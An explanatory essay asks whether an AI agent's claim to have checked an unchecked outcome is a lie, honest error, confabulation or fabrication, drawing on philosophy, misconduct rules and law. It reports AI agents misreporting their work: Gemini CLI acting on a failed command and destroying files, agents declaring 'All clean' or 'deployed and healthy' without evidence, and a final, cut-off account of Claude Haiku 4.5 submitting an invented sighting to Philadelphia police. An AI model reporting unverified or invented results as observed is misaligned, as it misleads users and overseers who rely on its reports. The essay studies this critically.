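# Reporting an unchecked outcome as observed: lie, confabulation, fabrication or honest error

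## The case and its parts

Someone reports an unchecked outcome as observed when they act, assume the action worked, and describe the result as though they had looked at it. This is an ordinary thing to do at work. For example, a night guard turns the key in the back door, walks on, and writes in the log, "Back door checked, locked." The door probably is locked, but the guard never tried the handle and would have written the same entry if the bolt had jammed. If it did jam, the entry could be called at least four things: a lie, an honest error, a confabulation (a baseless account given sincerely) or a fabrication (a made-up observation). The choice matters to the guard and to whoever reads the log the next morning, because each name implies something different about the rest of the entries.

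The same problem now arises with AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer and then report what they did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that software developers rarely follow such a system action by action. Its report therefore often becomes the main account of what changed, and another AI system that later takes up the work may depend on it too.

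### The Gemini CLI case

A well-publicised example from July 2025 involved Gemini CLI (command line interface), Google's open-source AI system for use in a terminal, the window in which people type commands to a computer. It can read and edit files, run commands and search the web, according to the package description in openports.pl's *The sysutils/gemini-cli port*. The user was Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. According to the Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, he described himself as a "curious product manager" trying out vibe coding, which means describing the software one wants in ordinary language and letting an AI system write the code.

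WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's post-mortem step by step. Gupta asked the system to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The system replied, correctly, that it could not rename a folder while working inside it, and proposed to make the new folder first and then move the files. It issued *mkdir*, the command that makes a folder, but the command failed and no folder was created. The system then issued the move commands as though the folder existed.

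When the destination of a *move* command does not exist, Gupta explains, Windows renames the file instead. The first file therefore took the name of the missing folder, and each later file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. Gupta looked for the new folder, could not find it, and asked the system to undo the moves. The system could not, because it was trying to retrieve the files from a folder that had never existed.

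The system's closing message, which became famous for its tone ("I have failed you completely and catastrophically"), also described what had happened to the files. As reproduced in Mashable's report *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), the message said that *mkdir* had "likely failed silently", that the system had "misinterpreted" the moves as successful, and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". The last claim conflicts with Gupta's analysis, according to which the files had overwritten one another and no longer existed. Even the confession seems to contain a claim about the files that the system had not established.

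The evidence for this sequence of events comes from one user, Gupta, and his log. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the event to 21 July 2025 and describes the loss as "reported" by Gupta and the tool as "allegedly" going ahead as if the folder existed. The entry links to his bug report and to what it calls a purported record of the whole session. WinBuzzer and Mashable both work from Gupta's account, although Mashable also corresponded with him. The mechanism is not unique to this case. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user's bug report on the support forum of the AI code editor Cursor, describes a very similar loss. A faulty renaming command gave some 883 image files the same name, so each overwrote the one before and a single file remained. That account also comes from the user alone.

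According to WinBuzzer, Gupta attributes the failure to the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which means reading something back after changing it to see whether the change worked. One command to list the new folder's contents would have been enough.

Nobody who discussed the case seems to have disputed that diagnosis, but they disagreed about what to call the behaviour. WinBuzzer described the system as "hallucinating" file operations and "misinterpreting" a failed command. In the same article, it accused an AI system from the company Replit of "lying about its tests". That system had reportedly deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, the week before. In a Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post, copied on the site frontpage, one reader complained that language models often "completely lie". Another objected that a lie requires an intention to deceive and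 that language models have none, and preferred "hallucinations or mistakes". A third saw little use in separating real intent from simulated intent and was content to keep saying "lying".

### What an AI agent leaves behind

Here, an agent is anyone or anything that acts and then reports, so the night guard is one. An AI agent consists of a language model, which is a program that produces text, and software that runs the commands the model writes. Each command is known as a tool call, and it might create a folder, move a file or run a test. The computer usually sends back some text, called the returned output, such as a list of file names or an error message. The output may also be empty, since many commands print nothing when they succeed.

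The model's only evidence of what a command did is the returned output, which can be poor. One reader in the frontpage thread had seen tools truncate output until it was useless, and cases in which the AI agent had no way to tell whether a command had failed. AI agents also make the opposite mistake to the one in Gupta's case. Another bug report on the Cursor forum, *AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did*, describes an AI agent that successfully moved or renamed files, treated the commands as failures and tried again in other ways, sometimes running the same operation twice. The user noticed that the chat's output window sometimes stayed blank although the command had worked, and suspected a connection.

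The transcript is the full, ordered record of the AI agent's messages, tool calls and returned outputs. The final report is the agent's account of the work at the end of a task. Yang and colleagues use a slightly wider notion, a complete account of the work at any point in a conversation, and call each checkable statement in it a claim.

Transcripts make this behavior easier to study in AI agents than in people. The guard leaves no record of whether he tried the handle, but anyone with an agent's transcript can see whether it listed the folder. A transcript records only commands and replies, though, not the contents of the disk. Yang and colleagues worked from stored conversations and could not restore the original machines, so they had to leave some disputed claims unresolved.

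### Reports A to D

In a simpler version of Gupta's task, a user asks an agent to move some files into a new folder. The agent issues commands to create the folder and move the files. It believes that everything worked and stops there, without listing the folder's contents. The files are not in the folder. There are four versions of the agent's final report to consider.

- Report A reads: "The files are in the folder."
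- Report B reads: "I checked, and the files are in the folder." The agent did exactly what it did before Report A. Only the wording differs.
- Report C has the words of B, but the returned output contained an error message.
- Report D has the words of B, but the agent never issued any command. It made no folder, moved nothing and listed nothing.

Each also has a lucky variant, in which the files did arrive. In A and B, the commands only need to have worked. In C, the error must have been harmless, which is fairly common. For example, *mkdir* typically returns an error when the folder already exists, but the moves still go through. In D, someone else must have moved the files, perhaps the user or a second agent.

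Report A contains only an outcome claim, that a certain state holds. Report B contains the same outcome claim and adds an observation claim, that the agent saw or checked that the state holds. In the lucky variant of B, the outcome claim is true, but the observation claim is still false because the agent has not looked.

Researchers who study AI agents do not all measure the same one. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studies "false success", a mismatch between an AI agent's claim to have completed a task and the actual state of the system. In one of Advani's examples, an airline's AI agent makes a false outcome claim by telling a customer that a $686 refund has gone to the customer's card when the database has no record of it. Advani looks for false success only among failed tasks, so the lucky variant of B cannot count, even if its "I checked" is false. Yang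 and colleagues instead compare each claim with the transcript. They distinguish misreported observations from overstated success, and they note that an inaccurate report can accompany work that succeeded.

### Four questions

Four questions sort these reports, and each has its own kind of evidence.

*Is the outcome claim true?* This depends on what is in the folder, not on the agent's state of mind or the wording of the report.

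*Does the agent believe the outcome claim?* This is sometimes hard to answer for a person, and for an AI agent it is disputable whether "believe" is even the right word. Gemini CLI's remark that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful looks like direct testimony, but it made the remark afterwards, in reply to a complaint. One reader in the frontpage thread thought that asking such a system why it did something yields only an imitation of what a human might answer. Another replied that the system can at least reread the transcript and make a guess. The example stipulates the belief in Reports A and B. That is much harder to do in C, where the agent had an error message in front of it, and harder still in D, where no action could have worked.

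*Did the agent observe the outcome?* The evidence would be a tool call in the transcript whose output shows the files in the folder. A move command that ran without an error is not enough, because on Gupta's account the moves did run, but they renamed files. An agent can also observe less than it reports. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an AI agent ran a code-checking tool and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line recorded 236 files and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the tool can print the same summary line alongside warnings, so the agent had seen that a check ran but not that the files were clean. In another case, an AI agent reported a new fix "deployed and healthy" based on a health result from the previous version, when the new one had not yet started.

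*Does the report present the outcome as observed?* Reports B, C and D do, because they include the words "I checked." Report A doesn't include them, and people disagree about whether a flat statement from someone who could easily have looked implies that they did. The question matters in practice, as shown by a case from Yang and colleagues that is roughly Report A, very likely in its lucky variant. An AI agent reported that an installation command had generated a certain file. The transcript showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but no later command confirmed that the file was there. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but their automatic detector flagged it because no later check confirmed it.

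| | Is the outcome claim true? | Does the agent believe it? | Did the agent observe it? | Does the report present it as observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | No (lucky variant: yes) | Yes | No | Not in so many words |
| Report B | No (lucky variant: yes) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report C | No (lucky variant: yes) | Doubtful, given the error message | No | Yes |
| Report D | No (lucky variant: yes) | Doubtful, given that it did nothing | No | Yes |

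Luck affects only the first column. A user who opens the folder and finds the files has confirmed the outcome claim but still doesn't know whether the agent checked for them.

The rival verdicts depend on different columns. If a lie is a statement that the speaker believes false and makes in order to be believed, A is not a lie, but B, C and D are lies when the agent knew it had not checked. Honest error fits A when the files are missing, and its defenders would extend it to B, arguing that the agent sincerely believed the files were there. Confabulation covers B, C and D wherever the agent sincerely believed it had checked. Fabrication is the reporting of observations that nobody made, so it covers B, C and D whatever the agent believed, even if every file had arrived.

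## The view that it is an honest mistake

The case for calling Report A an honest mistake is that the agent believed the files were in the folder and said so. Someone who says what they believe isn't lying, even if they turn out to be wrong. Almost all philosophers would agree that the agent didn't lie, though they disagree about how to define lying.

### The traditional definition

James Mahon surveys the rival definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On the traditional one, people lie when they tell another person something they believe to be false and intend that person to believe it. Mahon separates four conditions:

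- Statement: the speaker states something, in language or some other conventional sign.
- Untruthfulness: the speaker believes the statement to be false.
- Addressee: the speaker addresses the statement to another person.
- Intention to deceive: the speaker intends that person to believe the statement.

Report A is a statement addressed to the user, and the agent wants the user to believe it, as anyone reporting in good faith does. But it fails the untruthfulness condition, because the agent believes that the files are in the folder. An honest report can therefore have the same wording and intended effect on the reader as a lie, and differ only in what the writer believes.

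In Mahon's example, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The statement is false, but George is not lying if he doesn't believe it to be false. Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War, gives the reverse case. Fascist guards ask a condemned prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, but tells the guards that Gris is hiding in the cemetery in order to mislead them. Gris happens to be there, so the guards arrest him and let Ibbieta go. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, although his statement was true.

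The agent behind Report A is in George's position. An agent that reported success while believing the moves had failed would be in Ibbieta's position, and it would have lied even if every file had arrived. In *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think*, Pepp describes a speaker like George as incorrect but not untruthful. She thinks lying depends on a conflict between thought and speech, and she cites Thomas Aquinas's explanation of the Latin word for a lie as something "said contrary to the mind".

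The agent can be sincere even if it had no good grounds for its belief because it never looked. Neri Marsili points out in *Lying and Certainty* that the strength of a speaker's grounds has no bearing on whether the speaker is sincere. A guard who feels sure that the door is locked, only because he has locked it every night for years, is sincere when he says so. He may deserve criticism for careless habits, but not for lying.

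Dropping the intention to deceive from the definition of lying, as many philosophers now do, doesn't help the accuser either. Thomas Carson, one of them, describes a student who tells a dean that he didn't cheat. The student doesn't care whether the dean believes him, because this dean punishes only students who confess. Carson calls this a lie, but it wouldn't be one if the student believed what he said.

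### Whether a liar has to know the truth

Some more recent philosophers define lying even more narrowly, holding that people lie only when they say what they *know* to be false. Benton, in *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge*, takes the idea from a line he adapts from Mark Twain, that lying is telling someone something you know "ain't so". In his version, a liar asserts something they know is false and intends to appear to know, or at least believe, what they assert.

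Benton starts from the rule that people should assert only what they know. Lying then looks like the exact reverse, asserting the opposite of what one knows. John Turri similarly argues that lying is a way of cheating at assertion by knowingly breaking the rule. Marsili replies in *Lying: Knowledge or Belief?* that people also knowingly break the rule when they assert something they know they don't know, and they can do that while sincerely believing what they say, for example on a hunch.

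An agent that never looked in the folder could easily be such a person. Nobody in this debate would call it a liar, but Benton has terms for what it does. He calls an assertion reasonable when the speaker believes that they know, negligent when they never consider whether they know, and vicious when they believe that they don't know. The agent in Report A could fit any of these descriptions. It may take the absence of an error message as enough for knowledge, and then its assertion is reasonable even though the files are missing. If the question of whether it knows never came up, the assertion is negligent, and Benton would find it slightly irresponsible even if the agent did know. If the agent realises that it is guessing, the assertion is vicious, but lying in Benton's sense takes more than that, since a liar knows that the opposite is true. (Elizabeth Anscombe's claim that people know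 their own intentional actions without observing them might rescue some of these agents from the charge of guessing.)

Marsili argues against the knowledge account with pairs of cases. In one pair, Pinocchio owes a friend 15 liras and says that he doesn't have 15 on him, though he knows he has 20 in a hidden pocket. His twin believes and says the same, but some of his money has fallen through a hole in the pocket without his noticing. If he has lost less than 5 liras, what he says is still false, but his belief that he has at least 15 is true only by luck, so he doesn't know that he is saying something false. If he has lost more than 5, what he says is true. Marsili thinks most people would call both twins liars, but on the knowledge account only Pinocchio is.

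Ben Holguín, who also defends the knowledge account, suggests that the twins seem alike because they are internally alike, so both deserve some criticism even though only one has lied. Marsili answers that the two seem to deserve the *same* criticism, and adds a case where the speakers differ internally. Pinocchio becomes convinced at a séance that his grandfather left everything to Auntie Sue, and tells her out of spite that the money went to charity. A second nephew tells her the same after a notary has confirmed that she inherits. Pinocchio's evidence is worthless, so he doesn't know that his statement is false, but he seems to have lied as much as the other nephew.

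Benton accepts that such speakers do something wrong, but he would say that some of them tried to lie and failed. In a case that favours his side, a writer believes each claim in her long non-fiction book but expects that at least one is mistaken. If she asserts all the claims together as one statement, she asserts something she believes to be false, so the belief account seems to make her a liar. The knowledge account does not, because she doesn't *know* that the statement is false. The same puzzle would arise for an agent whose final report makes forty claims.

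Marsili's cases seem stronger to me, because the hole in the pocket makes no difference to anything the twin did. But the dispute doesn't matter for Report A. An agent that knows the files are missing normally also believes it, so requiring knowledge can only reduce the number of cases that count as lies. Benton even holds that a speaker who knows a statement is false isn't lying if he believes it when he makes it. He imagines finding his wife's phone at home, which looks like his own, and absent-mindedly using it to call her. For a moment he believes that she has her phone, although he knows that she doesn't, and if he told someone then that she had it, he would not be lying. By the same reasoning, if an agent received an error message but sincerely believed the moves had worked, as might happen with Report C, its statement about the files might not be a lie.

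### How sure the agent has to be

The honest-mistake view is harder to defend when the agent only partly believes its report. Suppose the agent is only 70% sure that the files moved, perhaps because the output was blank and it has seen commands fail silently before. If it reports flatly, "The files are in the folder," it doesn't believe the statement is false, but it expresses more confidence than it has.

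Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and write it as a number from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). In Marsili's example, George tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons. If George's credence is 0.75, Marsili says, the statement is inaccurate and perhaps misleading, because it misrepresents how sure he is, but it isn't a lie. If he is 0.75 confident that Iraq does *not* have them, the statement does seem to be a lie. Under a strict reading of the traditional definition, it still isn't, because he doesn't fully believe that it is false.

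Carson offers two ways to repair the definition of lying. In the stricter version, a liar believes that the statement is false or probably false. Marsili objects that "probably" may suggest more than 60% confidence, yet someone who is 60% confident that a statement is false also seems to be lying. In the looser version, a liar doesn't believe that the statement is true. This covers the 60% case, but it also covers people who have no idea whether what they say is true. Carson and Seana Shiffrin are willing to call such people liars, but Marsili and Jennifer Saul are not. Marsili's own condition falls between the two and requires the speaker to be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true.

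On Marsili's condition, the agent that is 70% confident its report is true is not lying, but an agent that is 40% confident is. In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili treats credences close to 0.5 as borderline. He also thinks a lie is a worse breach of sincerity the surer the speaker is that it is false, so the agent at 40% would be telling a fairly mild lie.

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, rejects both the traditional requirement that a liar believe the statement false and Marsili's replacement for it. He compares the traditional requirement to defining theft as taking property worth at least $100, and asks why taking $40 shouldn't count. He argues that liars are blameworthy because they expect to leave a trusting hearer with less accurate credences. He objects to Marsili's condition because a speaker who thinks a claim slightly more likely true than false can also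 expect to do this. He therefore requires of a lie only that the speaker expect it to make a trusting hearer's credences less accurate.

Krauss doesn't commit himself to one measure of accuracy, but a common one shows how his requirement works. It scores a credence by its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Let *c* be the agent's credence that the files moved and *h* the user's. By the agent's lights, the user's expected inaccuracy is

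*c*(1 − *h*)² + (1 − *c*)*h*² = (*h* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

The last term stays the same whatever the user thinks, so the expected damage is the change in (*h* − *c*)². Suppose the flat report moves the user from 50% to 95%. If the agent is 95% sure, the expected damage is about −0.20, meaning the agent expects the report to improve the user's accuracy. If the agent is 70% sure, the expected damage is slightly positive, at 0.02, because the user ends up more confident than the agent. If the agent is 40% sure, it is 0.29.

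The table applies each requirement to the flat report, keeping the assumption about the user in the last row.

| What a liar must do | Agent 95% sure | Agent 70% sure | Agent 40% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know that the statement is false | No | No | No |
| Believe that the statement is false | No | No | No, read strictly |
| Believe that it is at least probably false | No | No | Depends how strong "probably" is |
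| Be more confident that it is false than true | No | No | Yes |
| Not believe that it is true | No | Depends whether 70% is enough for belief | Yes |
| Expect a trusting hearer to end up less accurate | No | Yes | Yes |

Krauss's requirement is the only one that the agent at 70% clearly meets, but it has problems as a definition. The result depends on the hearer, since a more cautious user who moved only from 50% to 80% would end up closer to the agent's own view. The requirement is also too broad. If the user was already 95% sure and the report pushes them to 99%, even the agent at 95% expects to make the user slightly less accurate. It also excludes some obvious lies. Marsili, adapting an argument of Benton's, points out that a liar may be talking to someone who is already certain of the falsehood and so can't become less accurate.

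Krauss is more convincing about blame. A user who reads the flat report might delete the backup copies. The agent at 70% thought there was a 30% chance that the files were not in the folder, but it didn't tell the user, who needed to know. Writing "The files are probably in the folder" would have avoided the problem. Marsili's view is compatible with this, because he accepts that an attempt to deceive is worse the more risk it imposes on the hearer. He also notes that people judge overstating one's confidence more harshly than understating it by the same amount, so an agent that errs towards caution is less to blame.

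Jung (2026), in *Gradual Lies*, proposes treating lying as a matter of degree, measured by the gap between how strongly someone asserts something and how strongly they believe it. If a flat statement counts as full strength, the gap is 0.05 for the agent at 95%, 0.30 at 70% and 0.60 at 40%. Adding "I think" weakens the assertion and narrows the gap, while "definitely" does the reverse. This view fits the sense that the agent at 70% was a little dishonest. But it also makes almost every ordinary statement a very small lie, because people are rarely certain of anything. Marsili prefers to treat sincerity, rather than lying, as a matter of degree.

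All of this assumes that the agent has a single level of confidence to report, and Pepp's paper gives some reason to doubt that. She discusses a British professor who has consciously judged, on the evidence, that foreign degrees are as good as British ones, but whose hiring decisions show that deep down she thinks British degrees are superior. To protect university funding, the professor tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. She seems to be lying, even though in one sense she believes what she says. Perhaps the test is whether a speaker would mentally reject the statement on considering it, though Pepp finds counterexamples to that too. The night guard could be divided in a similar way. He walks off as though the door were locked, but he might hesitate if someone asked whether the bolt had caught. Hesitation alone would not make him a liar for Pepp, because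 she is inclined to think that lying requires rejecting the statement, not just failing to assent to it.

### Whether a lie has to be false

Philosophers usually want their definitions to match how people use the word, so several have tested whether ordinary speakers would call Ibbieta a liar. Turri and Angelo Turri (2015) presented people with a speaker who says something she believes to be false but which turns out to be true. When asked only whether she had lied, most participants said yes. When they could also answer that she had tried to lie but told the truth, most chose that answer. Turri and Turri concluded that people think a lie must be false, and Benton cites their result to support the knowledge account.

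Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann, in *Lying despite telling the truth* (2016), argued that the result came from how the questions were asked. Someone who has to choose between "lied" and "tried to lie but told the truth" may pick the second because it mentions a fact that seems important, without meaning to deny that the speaker lied. Three experiments designed as direct tests of the point supported the view that a lie can be true, as did a further experiment. According to Marsili, Turri and Turri retreated in 2019 to the weaker claim that typical lies are false.

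Critics of the simple yes-or-no question claimed that participants who answered it were adopting the speaker's point of view, which inflated the number who said that she had lied. Wiegmann (2023), in *Does lying require objective falsity?*, ran three more experiments and concluded that these critics had misread their own findings. The evidence now favours the view that people don't think a statement has to be false to be a lie, but their answers change so much with the wording that any claim about "the ordinary concept" of lying should be made cautiously.

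Both sides in these experiments were arguing about speakers who disbelieve what they say. Requiring a lie to be false as well would only narrow the definition, so Report A would still not be a lie.

### The claim to have checked

So far the agent's defence concerns only the statement that the files are in the folder. Marsili (2017), in *You don't say! Lying, asserting and insincerity*, notes that even a sincere assertion can be improper, because it is false or because the speaker lacks grounds for it. The agent in Report A may be at fault in both ways without being a liar. Some philosophers, including Jörg Meibauer, would also count it as a lie to state something true in order to suggest something one believes false. On that view, even Report A could count as a lie if its flat wording suggests that the agent looked.

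In Report B, the agent says outright that it checked. This claim is separate from the claim that the files moved, so an agent can be 95% sure that they moved and still know that it never listed the folder. If so, it believes "I checked" to be false, and the traditional definition of lying applies to that statement. The statement also meets the stricter requirement that a lie be false, because the agent didn't check, whether or not the files arrived. Report B is an honest mistake only if the agent also sincerely believed that it had looked, or had done something it took to be looking.

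## The view that it is fabrication

An agent that writes "I checked" without having looked has made up an observation. On the fabrication view, this is what is wrong with Report B, regardless of how sure the agent was about the files or whether they arrived.

On this view, the agent in Report B fabricated evidence by presenting a guess as the result of a check. The user already knew that move commands usually work and could have guessed that the files had arrived. A real check would have improved on that guess, because an agent that listed the folder would have seen if it was empty. The agent in Report B would have written "I checked" whatever was in the folder, so its report gave the user no more reason to believe the files were there.

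### The US rule on research misconduct

Science has some of the most explicit rules about made-up observations. In the United States, institutions that receive research money from the Public Health Service must handle alleged misconduct under a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93. The Department of Health and Human Services revised the regulation in 2024 for allegations that institutions receive from January 2026 onwards. The revised version, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". The definition contains nothing about whether the results are true or whether the researcher believed them.

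An institution considers state of mind at a later step, when it decides whether someone committed misconduct. To find misconduct, it must show that the person departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the allegation is more likely true than not. Honest error is not misconduct, and investigators must give due consideration to credible evidence of it. HHS proposed a definition of honest error but removed it because most people who commented on it thought it unnecessary.

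The 2005 version of the regulation used "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" without defining the terms. Under the new definitions, to act knowingly is "to act with awareness of the act". This wording greatly strengthens the fabrication view because it concerns the researcher's awareness of what she is doing, whether or not the result is correct. A researcher who writes down a reading she knows she never took acts knowingly, even if she is certain of the number.

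Recklessness in reporting results means "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism", as quoted in *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. HHS had first proposed "without proper caution despite a known risk", according to *Research Misconduct*, a summary by another firm, Foley & Lardner. Indifference is probably harder to prove. If the head of a laboratory suspects that an assistant is inventing readings, asks him about it once and accepts a vague answer, she has not been cautious enough, but she was not clearly indifferent.

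If moving the files were an experiment and the final report went into its records, Report B would be fabrication. The agent would have acted knowingly if it was aware that it never listed the folder, though whether an AI agent can be aware of that is a separate question. Report D would be fabrication on a larger scale, since the agent did none of the work that it claims to have checked. In Report C, the agent made up a check and left out an error message, so the report may count as both fabrication and falsification, the regulation's term for omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research.

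Whether Report A is fabrication depends on where the sentence appears. In a summary at the end of the experiment, "The files are in the folder" is a conclusion drawn from too little evidence, and the agent can claim honest error. If the same sentence is in a column headed "Observed", the agent is reporting an observation it never made, which is fabrication. These verdicts hold even if the files turn out to be in the folder.

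### Dry-labbing

Laboratory workers use the term "dry-labbing" for writing down the results of tests they did not run. The person who does it may have no doubt about the result. For example, a technician has to measure the nitrate in ten bottles of water from one well. The first five give 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 milligrams per litre. The technician is confident that the rest will be much the same and writes "5.0" for each of them without testing them. If someone later tests those five bottles and gets 5.0 every time, the technician's numbers will have been right.

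The numbers will also have been made up. The technician did not get any of them from a bottle, and would have written 5.0 for the eighth bottle even if it had contained 50. "Honest error" is an odd description of this entry because the number is not wrong. By filling in that row, the technician falsely claimed that someone had measured bottle eight.

Invented numbers can mislead even when they would all look plausible to a chemist. The five real readings average 5.0, with a standard error (the usual measure of how far an average may be off by chance) of about 0.07. Adding five invented readings of 5.0 does not change the average but cuts the standard error to about 0.03. A reader would think the laboratory knew the nitrate level about twice as precisely as it did, although the technician learned nothing after the fifth bottle.

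A notorious case of dry-labbing comes from forensic science, where the research rule did not apply. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory, tested suspected drugs seized by police. She admitted to investigators that she had grouped samples that looked alike, tested only a few of them and reported results as if she had tested them all. She also admitted contaminating some samples to turn negative results positive, which goes well beyond dry-labbing. In 2013 she pleaded guilty to charges that included tampering with evidence.

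The following year, in *Commonwealth v. Scott*, the state's highest court considered whether a man could withdraw his guilty plea because Dookhan had worked on his case. The court presumed misconduct wherever she had signed the drug certificate as an analyst, so he did not have to prove that she had mishandled his sample. He still had to show a reasonable probability that he would not have pleaded guilty had he known about her misconduct. Many of the samples she judged by eye were presumably the drugs she said they were, but nobody could tell from a certificate whether she had tested the sample.

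### Honest belief in the law of deceit

The law on false statements seems at first to favour the agent. Deceit is a civil claim that lets someone who relied on a false statement recover the resulting loss from the person who made it. The House of Lords set out the English rule in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company had issued a share prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. It had no such right without the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, and the directors had taken that consent for granted. An investor who had bought shares sued the directors and lost, because the judges accepted that they had honestly believed their statement, though without reasonable grounds.

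Much like the agent in Report A, the directors had assumed that something would go through and reported it as a fact. To prove deceit, the investor had to show that they made a false statement knowingly, "without belief in its truth", or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". The test appears in a textbook passage by Prosser and Keeton that Krivosha (1986) quotes in *Nielsen v. Adams*. "Recklessly" here requires having no belief that the statement is true. Hand (1926), in *Knickerbocker Merchandising Co. v. United States*, regretted that judges so often used the phrase "a reckless disregard of truth", because it had led people to confuse having no belief with believing too easily. Under *Derry v Peek*, an agent that believes too easily has not committed deceit.

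Report B also includes a claim to have observed the outcome, whereas the directors did not claim to have seen the Board of Trade's consent. If the prospectus had said, "We have the Board's written consent," their confidence that it would arrive could hardly have been a defence, because they would have known they didn't have it.

A case in Clark's *Intention Continued* supports this reading. A man accepted a bill of exchange for someone else, which meant promising in that person's name to pay it, and falsely said he had authority to do so. He honestly believed that the other person would approve and that the bill would be paid. The other person refused, and the man was liable in deceit to someone who had later acquired the bill. His honest belief about what would happen did not excuse his false statement that he already had authority.

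### Claiming a basis one does not have

A rule in section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, fits Report B even more closely. Under this rule, a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes that it is false, lacks the confidence in it that he states or implies, or knows that he "does not have the basis for his representation that he states or implies". The agent in Report B gives a basis for its statement, which is that it checked. If it knows that it never looked, it meets the third condition.

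Prosser and Keeton reason that someone who asserts a fact as though he knew it personally, while aware that he doesn't, intends to deceive people about "the extent of his information" more than about the fact. He may think the fact is probably true. Hand similarly wrote that some statements "imply knowledge at first hand", and that a person who makes one without such knowledge may be liable even though he believes it. The remark was an aside, since the case concerned a company that had promised its members permanent service for a single fee.

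In *Nielsen v. Adams*, a seller answered a question about her basement's history on the basis of what she said she believed about its current condition. Don Nielsen, who was viewing the house in Nebraska, asked the owner, Orlene Adams, whether she had ever had water problems elsewhere in the basement. "Absolutely not," she said. Rain flooded the basement about a month after he moved in, and behind the panelling he found wood rotted by years of damp. Adams admitted at trial that she had concealed earlier leaks, but said she had believed the problem was fixed.

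The jury found for Adams, but the Nebraska Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had listed intent to deceive as a separate element that Nielsen had to prove. According to Krivosha, it was enough that the speaker knew the statement was false or made it "recklessly without knowledge of its truth and as a positive assertion". A speaker who could show a reasonable basis for believing the statement would still escape liability. That defence would help an agent accused of misstating where the files were, because move commands usually work. It would not help an agent accused of falsely saying "I checked" unless the agent had some reason to think it had checked.

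Some American courts have gone further and held honest speakers liable too, which could cover Report A. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, found that their decisions could not be wholly reconciled. Most required at least that the speaker had no reasonable grounds for the statement, but many imposed liability regardless of good faith when someone made a flat false statement about a matter he had special means of knowing. An agent that could have listed the folder with one command has special means of knowing what is in it. Still, these decisions only weakly support calling Report A fabrication, because a court can hold an honest speaker liable for a loss without concluding that he made anything up.

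The lucky variants show how much misrepresentation law differs from the research rule. Greenberg Traurig's *common law fraudulent and negligent misrepresentation* (2019), a guide to Minnesota law, treats truth as an absolute defence, so a claim over the lucky variant of Report A would fail. In the lucky variant of Report B, the false "I checked" has usually caused the user no loss, which a claim for deceit requires.

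Professional discipline can be stricter, because its purpose is not to compensate anyone. Alexi's *the dishonesty of fraud*, a short legal memo, describes a Canadian case about a lawyer and loans secured on property. The appeal panel thought it irrelevant whether he believed in good faith that the properties were worth enough to support the loans. In its view, a lie told to support a loan was fraudulent even if the loan was well secured.

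### Swearing to what one does not know

Section 125 of the California Penal Code looks harsher than any of these rules. In perjury cases, it makes "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" equivalent to a statement of something one knows to be false. Read literally, it would apply to the agent in Report A if the agent reported under oath, because the agent states without qualification that the files are in the folder, which it believes but doesn't know.

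California's courts have read the section less literally. Perjury must also be wilful, and in *People v. Von Tiedeman* (1898) the state's supreme court treated an honest belief that the statement was true as a defence. The state's standard jury instruction on perjury also protects a defendant who believed the statement was true, even by mistake. The section can still apply to a witness who swears to something without believing it either true or false, but it would not apply to Report A.

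A prosecutor would not need section 125 for Report B, because an agent that swears it checked when it knows it did not has sworn to something it knows is false.

The table applies the rules to all four reports, assuming that the files are missing and that the agent knows it did not look. For the civil rules, it also assumes that the user relied on the report and lost something as a result. For perjury, it also assumes that the agent was under oath and that the report concerned something that mattered to the case.

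| | Report A | Report B | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research misconduct rule | Fabrication only if the record presents it as observed | Fabrication | Fabrication, perhaps falsification too | Fabrication |
| *Derry v Peek* | No deceit | Deceit about the check | Deceit about the check, and about the files if the agent didn't believe they had moved | Deceit about the check, and very likely about the files |
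| Restatement, on lacking the stated basis | Fraudulent only if the flat wording implies a check | Fraudulent | Fraudulent | Fraudulent |
| California perjury law | Honest belief is a defence | Perjury about the check | Perjury about the check | Perjury about the check |

### The Philadelphia tip

An incident in July 2026 involved a more completely invented observation. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in the form on a website that the Philadelphia police use to collect information about unsolved killings. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, whose supposed author claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" in the area at around the time of the crime. There was no such sighting, and the law professor Anat Lior points out in PhillyVoice that the page did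 not even describe a suspect.

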